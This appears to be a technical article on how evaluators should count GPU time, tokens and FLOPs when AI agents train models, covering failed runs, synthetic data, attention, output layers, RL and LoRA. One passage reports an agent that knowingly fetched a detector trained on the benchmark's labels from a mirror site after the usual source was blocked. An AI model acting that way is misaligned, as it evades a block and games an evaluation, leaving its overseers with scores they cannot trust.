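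### Failed runs and the search for settings

In the coding session described earlier, a training run used nearly six of the ten GPU-hours and contributed nothing to the submitted model. Retraining that model doesn't require repeating the failed run, so the compute needed to reproduce the result excludes it. An assessment of the agent should still include the run. If failed and exploratory runs didn't count, an agent could train twenty models and submit the best, and only that model's compute would count against the limit.

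If failed runs count against the limit, agents will try fewer risky ideas. That is acceptable when the agent caused the failure. If the organisers' server crashes, they should give the agent its lost time back so that the ranking doesn't depend partly on luck.

Whether to count the search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) is more contentious, especially in comparisons of training methods. Suppose a researcher tunes a new method over fifty runs, uses the published settings for the old method, and then compares one run of each. The two runs use equal compute, but the new method has had fifty attempts at finding good settings. The researcher could reply that tuning needs to be done only once because later users can adopt the settings. That holds only if the settings also work for other models and data.

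Excluding hyperparameter search from the compute limit favours methods that need a lot of tuning, while counting it favours established methods, because other people have already found good settings for them. Neither choice is fair in general, so the practical solution is to give every method the same number of tuning runs and report the compute used for tuning separately.

### Synthetic data and outside models

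*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts nearly all the work against the limit, but sets the limit in hours. A language model lists possible data sources and training settings, and an optimizer chooses which combinations to try. Each run has one GPU, for ten hours if it targets one benchmark and twenty if it targets six. This time includes finding and generating data, every training trial and the evaluations during the search. Only the final evaluation is excluded.

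The language model that draws up the menu also writes training data, and it runs behind a gateway rather than on the run's GPU. Its calls use up time, but Liu and colleagues describe no limit on tokens. In one search on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, most of the improvement came with the generated data. The score rose from 52.4 with existing data to 62.2 once the recipes included data that the language model had rewritten or corrected, and reinforcement learning and further tuning added another 2.4 points. The competing methods had the same language model and the same hours, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but "ten hours on one GPU" understates the computation behind the result.

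If compute used by outside models doesn't count against the limit, the best strategy may be to buy as much data as possible from the strongest one, and the evaluation then measures access to that model. The reasons for not counting it are mainly practical. Providers rarely disclose how much compute a call takes, and a data set or teacher model may serve many later projects, so counting all of its compute against one of them seems excessive. The teacher's compute can be much larger than the student's. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the compute. Including BERT's training makes the total about 34 times higher.

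Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, avoid the problem by barring outside models. They give an agent millions of similar items to process, for instance judging whether a product matches a shopper's search. The agent has ten hours, one A100 GPU and a budget of five million tokens, far too few to run every item through a large language model. It has to build something that uses fewer tokens, such as a small trained model or a program. It may call its own model, which counts against the token budget, but it may not call any other model through a provider's interface. Sonthalia and colleagues reason that future agents would otherwise do better simply because they had more models to choose from.

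The rule still allows the agent to download models and run them on its own GPU. In both of its runs on a task of extracting product details, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 put the whole workload through a downloaded model with 1.5 billion parameters, without training it further. This used GPU time but no tokens from the budget. The runs scored only 0.194 and 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.444 when Sonnet 5 answered a sample of the items itself. The same approach might have worked with a better small model.

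### The pretrained starting model

Pre-training a four-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs by the $6ND$ rule. That is more than 6,000 times what the H100 could perform in the ten-hour run. Including pre-training in the compute totals would make the differences between agents negligible by comparison.

Evaluators can safely leave pre-training compute out of the count when every agent starts from the same model. Liu and colleagues, for example, never replace the base model or merge it with other weights. If agents can choose their starting model, leaving pre-training out favors those that pick the model with the most of it. Counting it would correct for this, but often nobody can trace the compute used to train an open model, which is one reason Casper and colleagues exempt such models. They don't exempt a developer's own recent releases, and evaluations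 need a similar exception. If an agent uploads a half-trained model in one session and downloads it in the next, the compute it already used to train that model should still count.

A downloaded model can also bring in information from the benchmark's labels, as well as compute. In one run by Sonthalia and colleagues, an agent tasked with detecting AI-written text knowingly downloaded a detector trained partly on the benchmark's own labels. It used a mirror site because the usual source was blocked. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the run and discarded the contaminated result. A list of permitted models and data sets is safer than a general exemption for anything public.

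### The agent's own reasoning

An agent that reasons for longer may need fewer training runs, so counting only the work done on its GPU understates the compute it uses. However, the evaluator may only want to know how well the agent uses a GPU, and providers usually keep secret how much compute the agent's reasoning takes. The principles of Casper and colleagues don't settle whether to count this reasoning. They exclude human labour from a model's development costs, and the agent's reasoning replaces a researcher's labour.

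Sonthalia and colleagues count all model calls against a single limit of five million tokens, including the calls that drive the agent and those it makes to label data. Each output token counts as two, and each cached input token, which the provider has already processed, counts as a tenth of a token. As a result, the benchmark also tests how well agents manage a budget. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the tokens ran out, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required file. In one of those eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it should monitor the budget, then started a script to label thousands of items and soon ran out of tokens.

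A token budget also counts an output token the same whether it comes from Opus 5, at $25 per million tokens, or GLM 5.3 Flash, at 50 cents. If reasoning and training share one budget, setting it in dollars accounts for this difference. When the evaluation is mainly about training, a separate cap on model calls is simpler, and an agent doesn't lose GPU time by thinking too long.

### Evaluation during and after the run

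Agents test their models during development to decide what to keep. These tests influence the result, so there is a good case for counting them against the limit. Otherwise, an agent could test hundreds of versions and submit whichever scored highest by luck. But counting them gives the agent a reason to test on fewer questions, which makes each score less reliable. Exempting a few tests of fixed size would be a reasonable compromise when the organisers want every agent to have some dependable feedback.

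Liu and colleagues count development tests against the limit. In their own method, each trial uses half of the questions from most of the benchmarks. The final evaluation uses the full set, including the questions that guided the search, so it isn't an independent test.

Final scoring usually should not count against the limit, because the organisers decide how extensive it is. An agent would otherwise have to set aside time for something it can't control. But if scoring doesn't count, the agent can shift work into it, for instance by submitting a model that writes extremely long answers or makes many attempts at each question. The organisers can prevent this by limiting how much inference compute the submitted model can use.

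*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that falls between development and scoring. Agents write faster or more efficient software for training and running AI models. During a run, an agent can submit versions to a separate judge, which runs private tests and returns the results. In one task, the agent has one H100 for 24 hours and the judge has seven H100s. The total is 24 GPU-hours if only the agent's GPU counts, and 192 if the judge's GPUs also count for the whole period.

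The agent uses the judge's feedback to improve its work, so these tests are part of development. But it can't run anything else on the seven GPUs, and it didn't choose the size of the private tests, which cover 1,812 texts compared with 63 in the public ones. It seems best to count the judge's compute in the benchmark's published cost but not towards the agent's limit. The organisers can then limit the feedback directly, as Hu and colleagues do by restricting how many versions an agent may submit and how often.

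### Idle and queued time

Hu and colleagues count time spent waiting for feedback against their 12-hour and 24-hour budgets. This rule is easy to enforce and rewards agents that use the wait productively. If the clock stopped during every wait, an agent could plan its next experiments without using any of its budget, and might submit work just to get the extra time.

A GPU that the agent has reserved but isn't using should normally count as well, since nobody else can use it. Counting time spent in a shared cluster's queue makes results partly a matter of luck, because the wait depends on other users. The evaluator can instead start counting GPU-hours when a job gets its GPU and cap elapsed time separately, as *TasteVal* does, so that the agent can't keep reasoning for weeks while a job is queued.

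### One project with two totals

Suppose two agents each improve a copy of the same four-billion-parameter model equally well. Agent A abandons one run, makes several short ones to choose its settings, buys 100 million tokens of training data from an outside model with 32 billion parameters, and then trains on those tokens. Agent B trains once on 200 million tokens of existing data. The figures are invented, and compute is estimated using the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token for training and two for running a model.

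| Work | Agent A (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Agent B (10¹⁸ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Abandoned run, 60 million tokens | 1.4 | – |
| Short runs to choose settings, 50 million tokens | 1.2 | – |
| Development tests, 50 and 25 million tokens | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic data | 6.4 | – |
| **Total** | **11.8** | **5.0** |

Agent A used half as much compute as agent B if only the final run counts, but more than twice as much if everything in the table counts. Under the two questions from Erben and colleagues, only the final run counts, because the other items neither update the final model nor depend on its state. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, everything counts. Better measurement would not settle which agent was more efficient. The final-run total is useful to someone who already has the data and settings and wants to repeat the training, and the full total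 is useful to someone who has to start from the beginning.

### A model rule

For the ten-hour run, an evaluator could write the boundary as follows:

> You have ten GPU-hours on one H100. Time counts from when you receive the machine until you submit or reach the limit, whether or not the GPU is busy. Everything you run on the GPU counts, including failed runs, searches for settings, data generation and development tests. Your own reasoning and any other calls to your model count against a separate budget of $50, at the attached prices. You may not call any other hosted model. You must start from the supplied base model, and you may not use files from earlier sessions. You may download the models and data sets on the attached list at no charge, but running those models counts toward the GPU limit. Final scoring doesn't count. Your submitted model gets one attempt at each question and may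 write at most 4,000 tokens per question. If our equipment fails, we will stop the session and restore the lost time, but you can't continue working while the clock is stopped. Any work that these rules don't mention counts. We will publish the GPU-hours for the submitted model's training, other training, data generation, development tests and idle time, together with the cost of model calls.

The amounts are only examples. Rule 7 matters most when an agent finds a source of computation that the organisers hadn't thought of. Readers who prefer a narrower boundary can calculate their own total from the itemised report.

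## Counting operations from the model and the training method

Once an evaluator has decided which work counts, the easiest way to measure it is to calculate FLOPs from the model's dimensions and the number of tokens it processed. This gives model FLOPs, which include only the operations that the model's mathematics requires and exclude any other work the chip does, such as computing a result twice to save memory. The simplest version of this calculation is the $6ND$ rule. It is accurate to within a few percent for a large model trained on short texts, but a careless choice of $N$ can make it wrong by a factor of five, and in reinforcement learning it covers only part of the work.

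### Where the six comes from

The two FLOPs per parameter in the forward pass and the four in the backward pass come from the model's weight matrices. For every token, a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers into a list of $m$ numbers, each of which is a sum of $n$ products. That takes about $nm$ multiplications and $nm$ additions, or $2nm$ FLOPs. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, which add $4nm$ FLOPs and bring the total to $6nm$ per token. Adding up all matrices and all $D$ tokens gives $6ND$. Strictly, $N$ is the number of weights used in these multiplications, not the number of parameters in the file.

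The rule can ignore the optimizer. AdamW performs perhaps a dozen operations per parameter in each update, while the forward and backward passes perform six million per parameter if the update uses a million tokens. Normalization and activation functions also add a negligible number of FLOPs, but they take significant time. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write training programs from scratch, each for one model on one type of machine. In their profile of a model with half a billion parameters, these small operations and the optimizer took 24.4% of the GPU's computing time.

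He and colleagues measure efficiency with a fuller operation count than $6ND$. In their formulas, $h$ is the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token between layers), $f$ is the width of the feed-forward part of each layer, $s$ is the sequence length in tokens and $V$ is the vocabulary size. For attention, $h_q$ is the combined width of the query heads, which are used to look up information, and $h_{kv}$ is the combined width of the key-value heads, which supply it.

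| Part of the model | Forward FLOPs per token | Covered by $6ND$? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention projections, per layer | $2h(h_q + 2h_{kv}) + 2h_qh$ | Yes |
| Feed-forward part, per layer | $6hf$ | Yes |
| Attention core, per layer | $2sh_q$ | No |
| Output layer, once | $2hV$ | Only if $N$ includes it |

Training takes three times as many operations as the forward pass in every row. The next table breaks down the total for three of their models, all with 4,096-token sequences.

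| Share of training FLOPs | 130M model | 0.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parts | 37.2% | 56.5% | 76.5% |
| Attention projections | 9.9% | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| Attention core | 26.5% | 18.8% | 6.4% |
| Output layer | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| **Total per token (billion FLOPs)** | **1.07** | **3.21** | **50.5** |

If $N$ leaves out the output layer, as many published parameter counts do, $6ND$ accounts for 90% of the operations for the largest model and less than half for the smallest. Agents in evaluations mostly train small models, for which the corrections matter more than for frontier models.

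He and colleagues also criticize the rule for miscounting the attention projections in models where several heads share keys and values. This criticism holds only if $N$ comes from a shortcut, such as $12Lh^2$ for a model with $L$ layers and hidden size $h$, rather than from counting the weights in the actual matrices. For the 0.5B model, the shortcut gives 302 million weights, while the layers' matrices hold 359 million.

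### Attention and the causal mask

The attention core compares each token with others in the sequence and combines information from them. This computation uses no stored weights, so $6ND$ omits it. Comparing one token with $s$ others takes $2sh_q$ FLOPs per layer, and combining their information takes another $2sh_q$, for a total of $4sh_q$ per layer.

A language model may only look back, however, since it would otherwise see the token it is supposed to predict. The causal mask enforces this. The first token sees only itself and the last one sees the whole sequence, so the average token looks at half of it and the cost falls to $2sh_q$. Over $L$ layers, and including the backward pass, attention adds

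$$6Lsh_q \text{ per token with the mask, or } 12Lsh_q \text{ without it.}$$

In a typical model with $h_q = h$ and about $12h^2$ weights per layer, the masked term is $s/(12h)$ of the work required by the layers' weights. It reaches a tenth of that work when the sequence length is 1.2 times the model's width, and equals it at 12 times the width. Some models differ considerably from this. Qwen3 0.6B and the 0.5B model above both have a width of 1,024, but Qwen's heads are twice as wide in total. By the formulas of He and colleagues, Qwen's attention core takes 28% of the training FLOPs at 4,096 tokens.

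Sequence length matters more than anything else. Applying the same formulas to other lengths gives these shares for the attention core:

| Sequence length | 0.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 19% | 6% |
| 32,768 | 65% | 35% |

The relevant length is the span over which tokens can attend to each other. Training programs often pack several short documents into one sequence and mask them from one another. Four documents of 1,024 tokens in a sequence of 4,096 then need only a quarter of the attention computation. If a layer's attention is limited to a fixed window much shorter than the sequence, the window length replaces the average of $s/2$. When Opus 4.8 shortened this window in the speedrun, only the attention term changed, so a $6ND$ estimate would not have reflected the saving at all.

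Conventions differ on whether to halve the count of attention operations to account for the mask. Halving fits the definition of model FLOPs better, because the masked half isn't needed to compute the result and efficient code skips most of it. Counting the full amount is simpler and common in older formulas. The choice also affects reported efficiency. He and colleagues, who halve the count, report that their program for the 0.5B model reached 41.66% of the chips' peak rate, compared with 40.3% for Megatron-LM, a widely used training library. Without halving, the same run would appear to reach about 49.5%, a difference several times as large as the improvement over Megatron-LM.

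This does no harm if both sides of a comparison use the same formula, and He and colleagues state that theirs do. For their runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, however, they add in an appendix that they have not verified whether the log of the reference program, MindSpeed, uses the same count. They report a gain of 15.5% for a model with a billion parameters. Attention is 15.2% of that model's FLOPs, so the gain would disappear if the log left attention out, and the true gain would be larger than reported if the log counted it in full.

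### Embeddings and the output layer

The embedding table holds one row of $h$ numbers for each of the $V$ entries in the vocabulary. Converting a token means copying its row, which takes no multiplication, so the table should not be part of $N$. The output layer is the same size, but it multiplies the model's final result by every row to score every possible next token. This takes $2hV$ FLOPs, so the output layer should be part of $N$.

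What to subtract from a published parameter count therefore depends on whether the model is tied, meaning that one matrix serves as both the table and the output layer:

- In a tied model, the file contains this matrix once and training multiplies by it, so the total parameter count is the right $N$.
- In an untied model, there are two such matrices and only the output layer multiplies, so $N$ is the total minus one of them.
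- A "non-embedding" count usually excludes both and is too low in either case.

The error is largest for small models with large vocabularies. Qwen3 0.6B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and the matrix shared by its input embedding and output layer holds 156 million of its roughly 596 million parameters. Leaving this matrix out of $N$ lowers the $6ND$ estimate by 26%.

### Total and active parameters

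In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. $N$ should therefore be the number of active parameters, those that one token passes through.

MiniCPM5 16B-A3B, one of the models in *ForgeTrain*, has 160 routed experts in nearly every layer. Each token passes through 16 of them and through one shared expert that every token uses. The 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters in the model's name are round figures. The published dimensions give a total of about 14.8 billion, of which about 2.3 billion take part in multiplications for any one token. Including attention at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, training takes about 16.4 billion FLOPs per token. Using the total parameter count as $N$ gives 89 billion, more than five times that figure, while using the active weights without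 attention gives 13.6 billion, about 17% below it.

Some training runs also use parts that never appear in the finished model. He and colleagues trained one version of their billion-parameter model with an extra head that predicts further ahead. The head has its own layer and a second output layer, and takes 18.3% of the training FLOPs. If an agent removed such a head before submitting, a count based on the submitted file would miss its FLOPs, so the evaluator needs the training code as well as the model.

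### Reconstructing the count for Opus 5.5

In the pre-training task described earlier, Opus 5.5 trained a model with 680 million non-embedding parameters on 21.58 billion tokens. The rule gives 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for this run. Zhou and colleagues report 1.18 × 10²⁰, about a third more. Other figures in their paper explain the difference.

Of the model's 1,146 million parameters, 680 million are outside the embedding table and any separate output layer, which leaves 466 million for those two parts. All agents had to use the Qwen3 tokenizer, which has 151,936 entries, so there are about 3,070 parameters per entry. That fits either one shared matrix with a width of 3,072 or two separate ones with a width of 1,536. If the matrix were shared, all 1,146 million parameters would take part in multiplications and the total would be 1.48 × 10²⁰, far above the reported 1.18 × 10²⁰. With two separate matrices,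 the output layer adds 233 million to the 680 million, and $6 \times 913 \text{ million} \times 21.58 \text{ billion}$ matches the reported total. A width of 1,536 also gives a sensible depth, since 24 standard layers of that width hold 679.5 million weights.

The same reasoning reproduces all six of the agents' totals that Zhou and colleagues give as exact figures. (The first two models in the table appear to be untied and the other four tied.)

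| Agent | Output layer (millions of weights) | $6ND$ without it (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | $6ND$ with it (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Reported (10¹⁹ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 233 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 233 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 311 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 388 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 310 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
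| GLM 5.3, Codex | 233 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The output layer accounts for the whole gap in every case, with no remainder for attention to explain. The reported speeds seem to follow a different convention. Opus 5.5's run sustained 844 trillion FLOPs per second on each of the four GPUs while processing about 570,000 tokens per second. That is 5.92 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 5.48 billion from $6N$. Attention would explain the remaining 0.44 billion. With 24 layers and a width of 1,536, the masked formula gives 0.45 billion for sequences of 2,048 tokens. The unmasked formula gives the same value for sequences of 1,024, so the reported rate is consistent with either formula. Opus 5's run exceeds $6N$ by a similar amount, about 7%.

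Including attention would raise Opus 5.5's total to about 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations. This 8% difference hardly matters when the runs differ by a factor of two, but it would mislead somebody who combined the reported total with the reported rate. Dividing the total by the rate gives a training time of 9.7 hours, while dividing the tokens by the tokens per second gives 10.5 hours.

### The disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla

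Uncounted output layers once contributed to a large disagreement about how to divide a compute budget between a larger language model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Many developers followed this advice and trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each.

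Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and, by their account, the same compute budget.

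Researchers express these results as an exponent $a$, where the best model size for compute $C$ grows as $C^a$. Hoffmann and colleagues found an $a$ of about 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88 in their raw results and 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of data per update. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate schedule, because Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all runs instead of adapting it to each run's length.

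Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs and 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result, including its definition of model size, which left out the output layer. Then they changed one part of the set-up after another and measured the exponent on two data sets.

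| Set-up | $a$ on RefinedWeb | $a$ on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's, output layer not counted | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay adapted to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak. In the original set-up, warmup was so long that the small models had barely finished it when their budget ran out. Adapting the learning rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this adaptation essential. The final set-up reached their result without any decay.

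The first step, counting the output layer, was the largest, accounting for 38% of the total change on one data set and 48% on the other. These shares depend on the order of the changes, so they are only a rough guide to how much each error mattered. In this first step, Porian and colleagues changed only how they counted parameters and FLOPs, not how the models learned.

A counting error changes the exponent $a$ if the missing share of the work varies with model size, but not if that share is fixed. Porian and colleagues found that the missing share fell from roughly 90% for their smallest models to roughly 10% for their largest. Suppose that 100 times the compute really calls for a model 10 times as large, so that $a$ is 0.5. If the count captures twice as large a share of the big model as of the small one, the model seems to have grown 20 times and the compute 200 times, so $a$ appears to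 be 0.57. The optimal model size then appears to grow too fast, and extrapolating to much larger budgets multiplies the error. In the reproduction of Kaplan's set-up on RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter varied between 8 and 1,536 depending on the budget, compared with 14 to 16 in the final set-up.

Chinchilla is described as using the same training compute as Gopher, but how closely they match depends on how operations are counted. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, but $6ND$ gives 5.04 × 10²³ for its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The same rule gives 5.88 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which is 2% more than the first Gopher figure and 17% more than the second. An extra 17% of compute probably doesn't explain Chinchilla's better performance, but it could easily decide a closer comparison.

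Rules of thumb from this research can mislead when they are applied with a different definition of $N$. A popular one is Chinchilla's target of 20 tokens per parameter. In the pre-training task, Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in Codex, had applied such a ratio to the total parameters of the model it trained. It used 14.05 billion tokens, which is 21 per total parameter but 45 per non-embedding parameter. Zhou and colleagues give this as an example of an extreme split between model size and data. If the model has a separate output layer, the definition that Porian and colleagues use gives 29 tokens per parameter, which is much less extreme.

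### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most agents in these evaluations do post-training, which means further training a model that somebody else has pre-trained. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good answers and takes $6N$ operations per token plus those for attention, the same as pre-training. Prompt tokens count too, because the forward and backward passes both process them, even though the training program usually ignores prediction errors on them.

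Other methods add passes through the model, and sometimes through other models. The total is the sum over all passes, each of which takes $2N$ operations per token to read or write text and $6N$ to train on it.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers in each group more likely. Writing an answer takes $2N$ operations per token, and training on it takes $6N$, for a total of $8N$. Many versions also run a frozen copy of the starting model over the answers, so that training can penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. This raises the total to $10N$ per answer token. Some programs also recalculate the model's own probabilities before training, which adds another $2N$.

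**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) adds a critic, a second model that learns to predict the score. In the classic arrangement for language models, a third model, the reward model, supplies the score. If all of them have $N$ parameters, writing the answer and reading it with the frozen copy, the reward model and the critic takes $8N$ operations per token. Training the model and the critic takes another $12N$, for a total of $20N$. PPO often trains on the same answers several times, and four rounds would bring the total to $56N$.

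**DPO** (direct preference optimization) trains on existing pairs of a better and a worse answer, so it needs no new answers during training. Training on both answers takes $6N$ per token and running the frozen copy over both takes $2N$, for a total of $8N$ per token. If the agent generated the pairs for this run, the compute used to generate them is added to that total.

| Method | FLOPs per token, all weights trained | FLOPs per token with LoRA |
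|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $6N$ | about $4N$ |
| DPO | $8N$ | about $6N$ |
| GRPO without a frozen copy | $8N$ | about $6N$ |
| GRPO with a frozen copy | $10N$ | about $8N$ |
| PPO, four models of equal size, one round | $20N$ | about $16N$ |
| PPO, four models of equal size, four rounds | $56N$ | about $40N$ |

(LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, follows below.)

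In practice, the number of tokens is harder to get right than the coefficients. Take a GRPO step with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and eight answers of 200 tokens each. The model has to read the prompt only once to write all eight answers, so generation processes 3,600 tokens at $2N$ operations each. For training, however, most programs attach a separate copy of the prompt to each answer, so training processes 17,600 tokens at $6N$ each. The whole step takes 112,800$N$ operations. Counting only the 1,600 answer tokens at $8N$ would give 12,800$N$, almost nine times too little. Tool output in agent tasks has the same effect as a long prompt, since the model reads it and trains on sequences containing it but doesn't write it.

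Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs in the simplest version of GRPO, and more if the program discards some answers. Many programs discard all the answers to a prompt when they get the same score, because there is nothing to learn from comparing them. If the model generates three tokens for every token it trains on, generation accounts for half of the FLOPs. The share can be much higher, as in AlphaGo Zero, where it was over 99%.

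The runs by Zhou and colleagues in which agents trained a coding model by reinforcement learning fall in between. The three leading agents each collected between 4,259 and 8,193 attempts at coding tasks. Opus 5.5 trained the model on 3,533 of the attempts it collected. If the discarded attempts were about as long as the others, generation took roughly 30% to 55% of its FLOPs. Yet Opus 5.5 assigned three of its four GPUs to generation. Generating text one token at a time uses a chip much less efficiently than training does, so a FLOP count understates how much GPU time generation takes.

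The number of tokens can also change during a run. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a small model to predict from the first steps of an attempt whether it would succeed. During GRPO training on customer-service tasks, they stopped attempts once the prediction was confident enough and used the predicted outcome as the score. This cut training FLOPs by up to 47.3%, with success rates within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO. A count based on the planned number of attempts and their maximum length would not reflect this reduction. A full count would also include the compute used by the predictor, which processed every action and response with a separate text-embedding model and was trained on 50 attempts per task by each of three other models.

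The formulas for generation assume that the program stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Simple code sometimes doesn't, so the model processes the whole text again for each new token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that multiplies the work by about 500. The repeated work isn't counted in the model FLOPs because the mathematics doesn't require it, but it does use GPU time.

### Frozen weights and LoRA

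Training often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes all of them and trains only a pair of thin matrices added beside each large weight matrix. Each pair might hold 1% as many weights as the large matrix.

Freezing a weight saves only two of its six FLOPs per token, the two that calculate the weight's own correction. The error signal must still pass through the frozen matrices to reach the thin trainable matrices in lower layers. LoRA therefore takes about $4N$ FLOPs per token, plus a small amount for the added weights. For a four-billion-parameter model with 30 million added weights, that is 16.2 billion FLOPs per token instead of 24 billion. The saving is larger only if the lowest layers contain nothing to train, because the backward pass can then stop early.

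The same applies to freezing parameters without LoRA. In the reinforcement-learning task, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol independently chose to train only about 1.5 billion (5%) of the model's 29.9 billion parameters, leaving the routed experts frozen. Unless the backward pass can stop early, freezing the rest can save no more than a third of the FLOPs in the training passes. It did not change the FLOPs used for generation.

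Evaluators can count LoRA's operations in two ways. The dense-equivalent convention counts $6N$ per token, as if all weights were learning, while an exact count gives about $4N$. With a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the four-billion-parameter model gets about 417 million tokens under the first and 618 million under the second. The exact count is better for comparing methods, because doing less arithmetic is a real advantage of LoRA that the convention ignores. The convention is more practical in that evaluators don't need to know which weights were frozen and when. A submitted model may not reveal this, because an agent can merge the added weights into the large matrices before submitting. When an evaluator can't inspect the training code, the dense-equivalent figure is a safe upper estimate for the training passes.

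The one clearly wrong approach is to use the number of trainable parameters as $N$ in $6ND$. For the same model, this gives 0.18 billion FLOPs per token, which is too low by a factor of 90. A script that reads $N$ from a training library's summary of trainable parameters could easily make this mistake.

### How large the errors are

An evaluator who limits or reports FLOPs should publish the formula with the number, including how it handles attention, the output layer and frozen weights. Using the same formula for all runs matters more than choosing the best one, but even then the formula can favour some runs over others if they differ in model size or sequence length. The table gives each error relative to a full count, using the models and examples above.

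| Source of error | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention | Too low | 6% (8B model) to 19% (0.5B) at 4,096 tokens; 35% to 65% at 32,768 |
| Counting the masked half of attention | Too high | 6% (8B) to 19% (0.5B) at 4,096 tokens |
| Leaving out the output layer | Too low | 4% (8B) to 26% (130M); roughly 90% for the smallest models of Porian and colleagues |
| Counting a separate embedding table | Too high | About 25% for Opus 5.5's model |
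| Using total instead of active parameters | Too high | More than fivefold for the mixture-of-experts model |
| Leaving out an extra prediction head | Too low | 18% |
| Counting only the model's own updates in reinforcement learning | Too low | 25% (GRPO without a frozen copy) to 70% (PPO, one round) |
| Leaving out long prompts in GRPO | Too low | Almost ninefold in the example |
| Counting LoRA as full training | Too high | Almost 50% for supervised fine-tuning |
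| Counting only LoRA's added weights | Too low | 90-fold in the example |

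## Measuring operations with software and hardware counters

Counters measure work as it happens, whereas a FLOP formula depends on details that an agent can change during a session. A software counter adds up operations as the training program requests them, but it tends to miss some of them. A hardware counter records how busy the chip's arithmetic units are, so it tends to include work that the model's mathematics doesn't require.

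### How a software counter works

PyTorch, the library behind most training code, includes a counter called FlopCounterMode. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils* (2023), a documentation page last revised in July 2026, the counter intercepts each operation that runs while it is on and applies a formula to it. By default, the formula uses only the shapes of the inputs, so multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix adds $2mnk$ to the total regardless of the chip or how long it takes.

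The page's example trains a single layer with 16 inputs and 32 outputs on a batch of four. The forward pass takes 2 × 4 × 16 × 32 = 4,096 FLOPs. The backward pass usually needs two matrix multiplications of that size, but here it needs only one because there is no earlier layer to pass the error signal to. The total should be 8,192 FLOPs, two-thirds of the estimate based on six FLOPs per parameter per example. FlopCounterMode gets this right because it counts each operation in the backward pass.

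The *Flops Profiler* in DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training large models, measures only the forward pass and assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations. Its estimate for the same layer would be 12,288 operations.

The shortcut matters when most weights are frozen, as with LoRA, and when the program recomputes activations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. A program that is short of memory can discard them and calculate them a second time, which costs up to one extra forward pass. FlopCounterMode includes this extra pass. The DeepSpeed source code has a setting for it, but the default is zero. Leaving out attention, the two designs should give these counts per token for a model with $N$ parameters:

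| Training run | FlopCounterMode | DeepSpeed, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | $6N$ | $6N$ |
| LoRA | about $4N$ | about $6N$ |
| All weights trained, all activations recomputed | $8N$ | $6N$ |

An evaluator who counts two agents' runs with different tools could introduce a difference of a third or more between the counts, even though neither column is wrong.

Confusing units can also cause errors. Many tools report multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which combines one multiplication with one addition and so counts as two FLOPs. DeepSpeed prints both MACs and FLOPs, but the comment on its function that returns FLOPs wrongly describes the result as a number of MACs. Anyone who relies on that comment will double a figure that is already correct.

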